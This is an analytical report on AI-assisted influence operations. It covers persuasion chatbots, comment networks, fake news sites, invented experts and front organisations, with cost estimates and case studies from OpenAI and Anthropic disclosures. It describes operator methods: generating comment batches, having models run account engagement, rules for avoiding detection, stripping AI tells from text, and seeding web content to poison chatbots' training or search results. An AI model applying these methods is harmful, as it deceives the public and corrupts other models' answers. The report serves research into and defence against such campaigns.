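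The researchers then advertised on Meta's platforms for people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, at $3.63 each. Inference added 5 cents, for a total of $3.68 per conversation. If one conversation in 20 wins a lasting supporter, each supporter costs about $74. Offering people a dollar to take part lowered the cost per supporter to $53, and recruiting through the survey company Prolific lowered it to $48. The researchers call each supporter a vote, although they measured support for a policy.

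Inference made up 1.4 percent of the $3.68. If the model had been free, a supporter would have cost about $73 instead of $74.

The comparison with advertising, which came out at $100 per supporter, depends on a lopsided assumption. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as a real YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. The researchers used 1 percent for the advertisement but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect outside the survey, which they acknowledged could overstate how well chatbots work. The table below shows the result if both keep 14 percent.

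| Method | Cost to reach one person | Share of survey effect that remains | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | 5 cents | 1% | $100 |
| Video advertisement | 5 cents | 14% | $7 |
| Chatbot, recruited through Meta | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
| Chatbot, recruited through Meta | $3.68 | 14% | $526 |

The experts weren't asked about chatbots, and people who choose to start a conversation may listen more closely than people waiting for an advertisement to end. The true figure for chatbots could lie between the two in the table or outside them, so the estimate doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper than advertising. The model was already so cheap that the result depends almost entirely on how many people will talk to it and how much they listen.

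### Readers who can scroll past

Participants in persuasion surveys have agreed to take part and expect payment. In the British experiments of 2025, they could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but stayed for an average of seven exchanges over nine minutes. The researchers took this as a sign that people found the conversations engaging, but doubted that people would keep up such demanding discussions outside a survey.

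The Meta advertisements support that doubt. Of 8,253 people who saw the offer of a dollar for a conversation, 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages. If each of those conversations had the full lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the average effect on everyone who saw the offer would be about 0.04 points, close to the 0.05 points the researchers assumed for a video advertisement. With the same average effect, showing the offer to half of all American adults would produce about 57,000 supporters.

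A persona can avoid some of this difficulty by joining a discussion people are already having, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to open a chatbot. The people on r/changemyview had even asked for opposing arguments. People are unlikely to start chatting with a propagandist's bot, but they may answer someone who seems to share an interest of theirs, such as fishing. This may be the main value of the disguise, since pretending to be human made the chatbot no more persuasive once a conversation had started.

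However, few forums are like r/changemyview, where people ask to have their minds changed. The Zurich team commented on about nine posts a day there, and a much larger operation would soon run out of such people. On other forums, users can scroll past a long argument, and they see replies from people who disagree with it. Vargiu and Nai raise the same concern about political campaigns, where many messages compete for attention.

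### Swarms and imitation consensus

Propagandists can also use personas to make an opinion look popular, as astroturfers have long done. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that groups of AI agents could do this far better than older bots. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms.

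Their argument starts from the observation that people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. Agreement among many people is good evidence only if they reached their views independently. A swarm could place seemingly unconnected supporters in different communities, each writing in the local style, and have them like one another's posts. Readers would then overestimate how many people held the opinion, and some would adopt or repeat it without any single persona having to win an argument.

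The costs make this plausible. A thousand personas that each post ten times a day, with 20,000 tokens of history apiece, would cost at most about $260 a day in inference at DeepSeek's peak price. The same 10,000 posts, written by people at the Internet Research Agency's pace, would cost between roughly $8,800 and $10,900 a day in wages. A thousand accounts would add $100 at ten cents each, plus the cost of replacing those that platforms remove.

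Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional. They expect platforms to intervene if users start leaving, and note that people may move to smaller communities or rely more on trusted news outlets. They acknowledge that the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. One percent of users received 70 percent of the exposure to its posts. They think these results show the limits of an operation that depended on human staff, and that AI could help overcome those limits.

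Sceptics give more weight to how hard audiences are to reach and persuade. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect most people to keep consuming little political news, and think it will remain hard to change public opinion lastingly at scale. They agree that AI makes it easier for less capable groups to produce propaganda. The two sides disagree about whether a shortage of labour was what limited earlier campaigns.

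The 2016 figures fit the sceptics' view better. If a small group of users saw most of the posts, writing more of them might not have reached anyone else. But a swarm might spread its personas across many more communities than 400 employees could, so the older campaign's failure doesn't show that a swarm would fail. The persuasion experiments don't show whether a swarm would work either, because they tested one persuader at a time. To test the swarm argument, researchers would have to place several coordinated personas in some discussions but not others, then ask bystanders what they thought most people believed. After the dispute in Zurich, they would also need the participants' consent.

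Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. The examples of AI in recent elections that Schroeder and colleagues mention, such as deepfakes and fabricated news outlets, don't meet their own definition of a swarm. The two largest forum experiments described above don't meet it either, because GPT-4chan ran with little supervision but had no lasting identities, and a researcher approved each tailored reply that the Zurich accounts posted.

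## Political comment networks

The comment networks that AI companies have exposed are much simpler than the swarms Schroeder and colleagues warn about. Someone chooses a topic, a language model writes a batch of comments on it, and dozens of accounts post them. Staff then report the results to a manager or client.

### From a topic to a batch of comments

In June 2025 OpenAI described an operation of this kind in the Philippines, which it named "High Five" and linked to the marketing company Comm&Sense. The operators first gave ChatGPT political social media posts, especially about President Bongbong Marcos, and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then asked for large numbers of comments on each theme, in English and in Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. Dozens of accounts posted the comments on TikTok, under videos from five channels that the operation itself ran. Other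 accounts posted on Facebook, under news reports from mainstream outlets. The operators also used ChatGPT to write statistical summaries and sales pitches, probably for their current client and future ones.

The comments were typically no more than ten words long. Someone who types 40 words a minute could type a ten-word comment in 15 seconds, which would cost 2.3 cents at Musser's midpoint wage. Typing 5,000 of them would cost about $114, so the company can't have saved much on typing. The model may have saved more time by supplying thousands of different things to say.

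The TikTok accounts posted no videos, followed nobody and had at most about ten followers. The Facebook accounts typically had no friends.

A single operator in Kenya worked in a similar way, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, then had Claude turn them into batches of exactly 50 tweets meant to look spontaneous. Some batches came with a button for copying all the tweets. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices. The operator used the same template to promote retail brands, adding a link to every fifth post.

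Networks can also stage conversations. The same June 2025 OpenAI report exposed "Sneer Review", a probably Chinese operation in which one account posted a comment and several others replied. The Internet Research Agency had paid three people to do this on forums. One TikTok video falsely accused Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment, of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI saw the operators generate 220 comments for this video, which displayed 199 in total, so most of the visible discussion was probably fake. The operators disguised their accounts carelessly. One account with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and others with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English.

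"Trolling Stone" had a longer chain of command. It defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. It involved users in several countries, including one in Pakistan with links to a firm for hire. OpenAI found that this user had received instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day and for the team to send daily progress updates.

Most of Trolling Stone's comments appeared under articles that the operation had also generated. The main exception was a set of complaints about *Rolling Stone*'s Argentinian edition, which had published an unflattering article about Rudnev. The accounts left these complaints under the magazine's posts about music, where one user replied "eh????".

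### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can seldom tell whether a campaign changed anyone's mind, so they often rate how far it spread. The usual tool is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. *The Breakout Scale* defines six categories by what investigators can observe as soon as a post appears.

| Category | How far the operation spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
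| 1 | One community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | High Five |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Sneer Review, if the engagement was genuine |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it | Trolling Stone |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of the operations in this section |

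Dark Clark was a Russian operation that ran a front research centre in Latin America. It was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

An operation can be in a higher category without having a larger audience. Trolling Stone's Facebook pages had a few hundred followers each, and their posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI still placed it at the low end of Category 4 because regional news sites in Argentina had published some of its articles. High Five is in Category 2, although views of its TikTok videos ranged from under 100 to over a million. OpenAI doubted the higher figures because so many of the comments were fake.

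The scale also doesn't measure persuasion. Brookings, the think tank that published it, presents it as a way to estimate impact without measuring changes in people's behaviour. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which an operation has influence only if people behave differently from how they would have without it. None of the investigations described here had a comparison group that could show this.

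*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also notes that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but works less well for those that don't need a large audience.

### China's "cyber special operations"

The most detailed account of a large network comes from status reports that someone connected to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit. The reports described "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad. OpenAI published its findings in February 2026, after banning the user's account. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters that the effort was "industrialized" (Axios, *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*, 2026).

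According to one report, the user's province had 300 operators, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams had thousands of fake accounts. They also ran open-weight models on their own machines, and the user said the models they had tried included DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese. OpenAI matched some of the user's claims to online activity, including rare hashtags, but couldn't confirm the staffing or the use of these models.

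In one update, the user wrote that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of these had received over 300 shares or comments. By that measure, the success rate was below 0.3 percent. The rate may be even lower for engagement from outside the network, because the network's own accounts could have supplied some of the shares and comments. A post can still reach readers without getting 300 responses, though. The user had little reason to understate the results to a superior, so the low figure is more believable than a high one would be.

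Three hundred people is a large staff for 50,000 posts. They could write 60,000 by hand in one shift if each met Cyber Front Z's quota of 200 comments. Writing 50,000 posts by hand would cost about $18,000 at 36 cents each, while employing 300 people for 160 hours each at Musser's midpoint wage would cost about $263,000. If the posts were a month's output from the whole provincial team, getting the text for free would have saved at most 7 percent of the team's wages.

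This comparison is rough, because the user's unit may have been smaller than the provincial team and OpenAI doesn't say how long the posts took. The user also described millions of posts on Chinese networks. Writing one million comments by hand would take 300 people about 17 shifts each at Cyber Front Z's pace, so the savings on domestic propaganda could be much larger. There are no staffing figures from before the teams had language models, so it's impossible to tell whether the models replaced anyone. If the user's account is accurate, though, a campaign with access to free models still employed hundreds of people.

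Many of the tactics in the reports needed people for tasks other than writing. The user described plain-clothes officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographing them and sharing the pictures online. Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident about public statements, and forged documents from an American county court to try to get a social media account removed. The user mentioned more than 100 tactics.

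Ordinary posting could attract very little attention, as a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi shows. The campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, and in late October 2025 accounts began posting memes that accused her of links to the far right. The YouTube videos OpenAI found had at most four views each, and posts on X typically got no response. The most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views.

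Platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, according to the user. Replacing them would cost about $20 at the average price of verifying an account on X, plus the time to set them up. Some successful posts may have disappeared with these accounts, so the surviving posts could understate the campaign's reach.

### The work that models took over

The operators in these cases used models for drafting, translation, paperwork and code. Drafting is the most visible use but may not be the most valuable.

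*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes a large Chinese industry that monitors public opinion for government offices and sells tools for influencing it. These companies have plenty of customers at home but few staff who can write well in foreign languages, a shortage that money alone may not fix quickly. Local governments, including those of small cities, now want to monitor Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts there. A language model can translate, so a company can offer this service without first hiring people who write fluent English or Japanese.

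In nearly every case, operators used ChatGPT for paperwork. Sneer Review's operators used it for a performance review that listed the platforms they had targeted and the steps for maintaining accounts. Dark Clark's operators mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it for campaign material. OpenAI may see a disproportionate amount of paperwork if operators write their posts with other companies' models. Even so, operators seem to have had to report on their work, and this seems to have taken enough time to be worth automating.

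OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes "Data Center Bandwagon", a campaign probably run by a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and create images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They posted these on X with links to genuine news stories.

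The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, and used it to extract usernames and format data for spreadsheets. These uses reduce the work of running accounts as well as writing. In reports that ChatGPT helped write and edit, the operators discussed building believable personas, keeping backup accounts and combining ordinary posts with Facebook advertisements.

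OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the debate over data centres, and the operators were exploiting concerns that many Americans already had. The operators could have downloaded a capable Chinese model for free, and OpenAI doesn't know why they used ChatGPT instead. Price evidently wasn't the deciding factor, and they may have preferred ChatGPT's English or found it convenient.

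People still chose the targets and the message. In Kenya, the operator decided on the political line before asking Claude for tweets. Trolling Stone's instructions came from other people, and Data Center Bandwagon's staff told ChatGPT which argument to make about electricity prices.

People also supervised the commenters. Ohlberg found that the commercial systems for managing Chinese commenters let administrators assign tasks, distribute talking points, coordinate the timing of comments and track what each person had posted. One company advertises its system's main features as monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance. Cyber Front Z's curators did much the same jobs with screenshots.

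Some operations kept human approval even after automating much of the writing. Anthropic found that people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had given an AI agent lasting memory files with approved sources, banned words and rules for avoiding detection. The agent could produce material without someone directing each session, but a committee still had to approve it. In another operation, managers used Claude to help supervise employees by scoring their articles and recommending whom to dismiss.

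In October 2025 OpenAI reported that malicious users were generally adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. An administrator may still have to assign each comment and a worker may still have to post it, which limits the savings.

### Using a model to run the accounts

In April 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence-for-hire service that controlled more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the service used Claude to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, based on its persona's politics and the client's aims. If the account was going to comment, Claude also wrote the reply in the appropriate language.

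This automates work that a supervisor or an experienced commenter would otherwise do, and it costs little. If each of 100 personas considered 100 posts a day, using 1,000 tokens per decision, the 10,000 decisions would cost at most about $13 at DeepSeek's peak price. A person who took ten seconds over each would need almost 28 hours, which would cost $152 at Musser's midpoint wage. Deciding when to stay silent also makes an account look less like a spammer's, which might help it last longer.

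The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the people behind them replied or paid attention. None of the content went viral. Anthropic says the operator wasn't aiming for that and preferred to promote moderate political views over a long period. The Breakout Scale has no category for a campaign that succeeds slowly in ordinary conversations.

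GoLaxy, a Beijing company, seems to have had similar ambitions. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010, though Defense One (2025) notes that there is no public confirmation that the government controls it directly. The Record reports that 399 pages of its documents reached researchers at Vanderbilt University, who archived them online. *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, describes a company that collects personal data, builds profiles of its targets and uses AI to spread propaganda. According to Lawfare, the company's documents call the product a "Smart Propaganda System" and describe operations concerning Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024.

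In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson argued that AI-driven propaganda was already "operational" and "sophisticated". GoLaxy denied having built a bot network or tools for psychologically profiling individuals. Ohlberg is more cautious than the essay. She reports that GoLaxy was experimenting with systems that write and distribute comments, reposts and likes on their own, but that researchers found that the accounts named in its files were still at an early stage of development. Across the industry, fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly in testing, and most products still needed human operators.

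Ohlberg's reading fits the evidence better. GoLaxy's internal documents can show what it wanted to build and sell, but the accounts it had managed to deploy didn't yet appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. The documents are still useful evidence of demand, since GoLaxy was one of many companies competing for the same government customers.

By 2026 a company in Istanbul was selling a platform with more than 1,000 fake X accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysian voters. Anthropic found that the platform's developers had used Claude to build much of the software. The platform made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and regularly changed their internet addresses. Users could set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2. The platform's dashboards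 recorded millions of views and likes, but those figures came from the operators' own software.

In early 2026, a leading model still had difficulty running such a network without people. In Anthropic's tests, summarised in *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, Claude Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most steps. It couldn't manage personas and networks effectively or coordinate content delivery by itself. More capable models have appeared since, so this result may be out of date.

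### Failure, or an aim other than persuasion

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that most of the content it had traced drew little or no genuine engagement, although it had banned some operators before they could build an audience. The simplest explanation is that the campaigns failed. Their accounts had few followers and often talked mainly to one another, so posting more did not bring them more readers. This fits Data Center Bandwagon and the campaign against Takaichi well, because both needed to reach a national public to achieve anything.

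A campaign can fail to influence the public and still satisfy the people paying for it. Trolling Stone's instructions set a daily number of posts, and High Five's operators prepared statistics for their pitches. A contractor who promises thousands of comments can deliver them whether or not anyone reads them. OpenAI thought Trolling Stone was designed to create the appearance of engagement rather than actual engagement. Language models suit that goal because they reduce the cost of meeting a quota.

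Other campaigns may not need the public to respond. In flooding, for example, accounts post so much that readers struggle to find anything else. High Five's operators wrote in their prompts that they wanted to "inundate" comment sections. They generated several hundred comments for one Facebook post by the broadcaster ABS-CBN, at most a few percent of the post's roughly 23,000 comments. Matching the existing discussion would have taken another 23,000 or so. Generating the text would cost about $7 at DeepSeek's price, while buying that many ready-made comments at five cents each would cost around $1,150. The operators would also have had to get the comments past Facebook's moderation.

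It takes far less to overwhelm one person. The Chinese law enforcement user claimed that operators in a campaign against a pro-Taiwan account on X had posted hostile comments from more than 50 fake accounts and sent terrorist images in private messages. The text for 50 accounts each posting 20 times a day would cost 30 cents a day at DeepSeek's price, or about $365 if people wrote it at Musser's midpoint. The posts can distress the recipient even if nobody else likes or shares them. However, insults don't have to be original, so operators could also save money by reusing the same ones.

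Engagement figures don't measure harassment that works through a platform's reporting and search systems. The user described provoking a dissident called Hui Bo into arguments on X, then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. Operators also created dozens of accounts resembling his so that people searching for him would find those instead. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account and that several of the imitations appeared in search results, but it couldn't confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction.

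Low engagement is good evidence that a campaign to change Japanese or American public opinion failed, but weak evidence about whether a campaign to silence a dissident did. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. Hui's account and two other targeted accounts were still active at the end of November 2025, so the harassment hadn't silenced everyone. Researchers could measure its effect by checking whether targeted dissidents' posting fell more after an attack than that of similar critics whom the operators left alone.

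## Planted articles, imitation news sites and front organisations

Comment networks publish thousands of short texts through accounts that readers have little reason to trust. Other operators produce a few long texts and rely on the credibility of a newspaper, an expert or a research institute. A reader who would ignore a claim from an unknown account may take it seriously in a newspaper column, which also reaches the newspaper's existing readers.

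Writing is a small expense in this kind of operation. If an article takes four hours to write, 100 articles cost about $2,200 at Musser's midpoint wage, or $10,000 if a fluent writer charges $25 an hour. A language model that wrote them for free would save no more than that, even if the campaign ran for a year. The operator also has to invent a believable author or institute and get editors to publish the work. Imitation news sites need far more text, because a site without fresh news looks abandoned.

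### DC Weekly before and after it adopted a language model

The best before-and-after measurement comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study of DC Weekly. This site posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian-linked operation. Its operators used an off-the-shelf website template and made-up journalists. They published more than a dozen fabricated stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, among a steady flow of ordinary news, probably to make the site look genuine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

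The researchers downloaded an almost complete record of the site and analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023, nearly 100 a day. They could trace every article published until 20 September to a small group of other websites, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. The operators had copied the text word for word, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with DC Weekly's.

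From 20 September the wording was new, but many articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published elsewhere the same day. One article from the first day included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its opinions weren't necessarily those of Fox News. The operators evidently hadn't read it before publishing it. Other leaked notes showed that they had told the model to favour Republicans and to be cynical about NATO. They also had a model score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite.

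After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. Its output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before the drop as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

The evidence that the site covered a wider range of topics is weaker. The researchers used software to sort the articles' vocabulary into 28 topics and estimate the share of each article, *p*, that belonged to each topic. They then calculated each article's entropy:

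H = −Σ p × log(p)

An article about a single topic scores zero, and one that mixes several topics scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55 percent, although the paper calls it almost double. The score measures only the mix of topics within each article, so a site could cover all 28 topics and still average zero if every article kept to one.

Better evidence comes from the site's sources, which expanded from a few highly partisan outlets to include mainstream American news and Russian-language state media. The subjects also changed. A second program rated how well the statement "The text mentions guns" fitted each article, and the average score rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of Ukraine and of Israel, which Hamas attacked that October. The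 researchers couldn't tell whether the operators intended the change.

To measure persuasion, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and tested them on 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made people more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and twenty articles are too few to rule out a modest one. People found the site about equally credible in both periods. The older articles were copied from other outlets, so the study was comparing the model's articles with the work of professional partisan writers.

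### Why output rose when the text was already free

Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have changed inside the operation when it adopted AI. The operators could have hired staff, received more money, or decided to publish more and then chosen a model to help them. The study covers one site and has no information about the site's costs.

DC Weekly's operators were already stealing their articles before they used a language model, so the model didn't save them the cost of writers, which is the usual explanation for using one. More plausibly, it gave them more material to steal. Someone who copies articles unchanged has to find ones that already have the right slant, but a model can turn a neutral report, or a Russian one, into an English version with the slant added. Rewriting all 22,889 articles would cost about $60 at DeepSeek's peak price, allowing 2,000 tokens for each.

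The increase in output shows that an operator can automate one of the more tedious parts of running a fake newspaper. It doesn't show that the propaganda reached more people, because most of the extra articles were background for the invented stories and the study didn't measure how many people read either kind.

Language models make an exposed site easier to replace. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site DC Weekly in December 2023. Within months, sites using the same methods appeared, posing as newspapers from other American cities. In 2024 the security company Recorded Future reported on a Russian-linked network, which it called CopyCop, that used language models to rewrite articles. A model could fill a new site with 3,000 rewritten articles for about $8, so replacing the text of a closed site costs little. A new site still has to attract readers and links.

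Some operators imitate an existing newspaper instead of inventing one. Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign, publishes false stories under the names of real foreign outlets. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, investigated the people behind it, who include Foreign Ministry officials, Security Council staff and political strategists. Employing them costs far more than using a model to write articles.

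### Scholars and journalists who didn't exist

In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described "No Bell", an operation that placed articles on African news websites. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to one ChatGPT account, probably in Russia. The operation's name comes from an article arguing that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

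Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a political scientist with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database. His photograph matched one on an old profile of a law student in St Petersburg. His name was on 53 articles, although OpenAI doesn't say that ChatGPT wrote all of them.

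The model drafted long articles and social media posts, but a person still edited them. The user pasted Russian instructions from a manager, including corrections and detailed feedback, and also asked for text without em-dashes, which many readers associate with AI. In one article on a Ghanaian site, someone had deleted the dashes and left a garbled sentence.

The articles reached people because established websites published them. The operation's own Facebook pages had tiny audiences. One had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three newer ones had almost none. OpenAI put No Bell near the bottom of Category 4 on the Breakout Scale because of the published articles.

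An Iranian operation called "Bogus Bylines" used the same method with seven invented writers. Nearly 100 of its articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Some of these were reprints. *Erfundene Journalisten* (Iran Journal, 2026) reports that the operators gave ChatGPT instructions in Persian and used it to revise articles and write covering letters to editors. Meta had already encountered one of the seven names, Michael Harrison, when it stopped an Iranian campaign in March.

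Another of the writers was "Ervin B. Hoskins". Mina (2026) recounts in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that a small Florida newspaper published his column warning Americans about the consequences of war with Iran. He also had articles on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, but NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) points out that they were in a community section where anyone can publish without an editor's review.

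They had more success with Middle East Monitor, a British outlet. NPR cites an NBC News count of at least 21 articles there by four of the invented writers. The outlet's *MEMO statement on articles removed following OpenAI's report* (2026) refers to "a small number of recent articles". If the NBC count is right, about a fifth of the operation's known publications appeared in this outlet, so a few trusting editors can account for much of such a campaign's success.

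In Bogus Bylines, the operators also used ChatGPT to generate batches of comments in English and Persian, which OpenAI found attracted few likes, views or replies. One of the outlets that published the operation's articles had almost two million Facebook followers, but CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) that many of the articles also drew few comments or reactions. Publication gave the operation a larger potential audience, but it's unclear how much of that audience paid attention.

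Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson and one of Wack's co-authors, told NPR that AI did more than save the Iranians time. It gave them English that seemed authentic enough for real outlets to publish. He thinks a similar operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier. AI probably saved little in wages, because the operation needed only six or seven articles a month over 15 months, a reasonable workload for one good writer. The more valuable benefit was that the operators no longer had to find a fluent English writer willing to work for them.

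### The Burke Institute's stolen research

The International Burke Institute claimed to be an expert community based in Israel. Its website listed famous thinkers such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia over Western countries. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) connected the institute to a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia.

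OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. A paper on migration from the Migration Policy Institute, an American think tank, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The website's own reports were cruder. One called Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a machine translator had left the Russian word for traffic light unchanged.

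Copying papers was cheap, but a model could also write 10,000 tokens, about 7,500 words, for just over a cent at DeepSeek's peak price, so price alone doesn't explain why the operators didn't generate them. Genuine papers had already passed through editors and contained real research, so a visitor who read one would find nothing odd about it. But anyone who searches for a sentence from a stolen paper can find the original.

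The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the institute on X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram, and told it to hide signs that they were Russian. They also had it reply to real Substack users and ask them to follow the institute. Most of the posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of Category 3.

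Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes how the institute tried to gain authority. The institute listed at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, where Brandt works, who had never heard of it. UNICEF denied being its partner. Meta found that the operators had also tried to place invented papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites. The article's introduction says the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute, "complete with papers", but OpenAI found that its models hadn't written the material on the website.

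One person on the list learned about it only when Fortune (2026) contacted her, and some of the scholars listed had died before the institute existed. The institute rejected the suggestion that it wasn't a legitimate think tank. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but couldn't establish how they were connected to the Russian operators. If so, the institute had some human help that a model couldn't provide.

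### Dark Clark's unwitting researchers

Dark Clark's operators hired people to do genuine research. Their front organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, claimed to study the Indian diaspora there and the region's relations with India. Its supposed head, Mia Clark, was an AI-generated persona. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* concludes that Russians probably controlled the centre, since their reports discussed its wage scales and hiring and firing decisions.

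The centre's local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, and they seem to have produced most of its original content. They apparently worked in good faith, without knowing who employed them. The operators could have generated the reports with a language model for almost nothing. At DeepSeek's peak price, one researcher's monthly salary of $500 would buy over 100,000 articles of 3,000 tokens each. But a model can't replace staff whom outsiders can meet and who sincerely believe the institute is real.

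Besides reports to their superiors, the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The operation spread one recording in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it. A short recording can prompt a government denial at a tense moment, and its script takes little time to write with or without a model.

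The operation's Category 5 rating comes from a hoax in Peru. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader. Many Poles revile Bandera because his movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one of the events, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

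That result depended on an impersonation, a school, two news outlets and a politician with a reason to react. AI-generated posts played no obvious part. The evidence that the operators caused the event comes partly from their own reports, and OpenAI found that they had taken credit for other events they weren't responsible for. The rating also reflects one politician's response, which is weak evidence of how many people the story persuaded.

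Russian operators used a similar method before language models were widely available. In 2020, according to NPR, people linked to the Internet Research Agency posed as an independent news outlet. OpenAI said that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

### The Pravda network and propaganda for chatbots

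The Pravda network may not need human readers. It consists of around 150 websites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. That is about 66 articles a day per site. The network copies its articles from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. Having a model rewrite or translate them all would cost about $9,500 at DeepSeek's peak price, but republishing them requires no model.

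*Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. Companies that plant product recommendations on Reddit also hope to influence chatbots' answers. Propaganda can get into those answers if an AI company trains a model on the articles, or if the chatbot finds them when it searches the web. People who worry about deliberate attempts to do this call it "LLM grooming".

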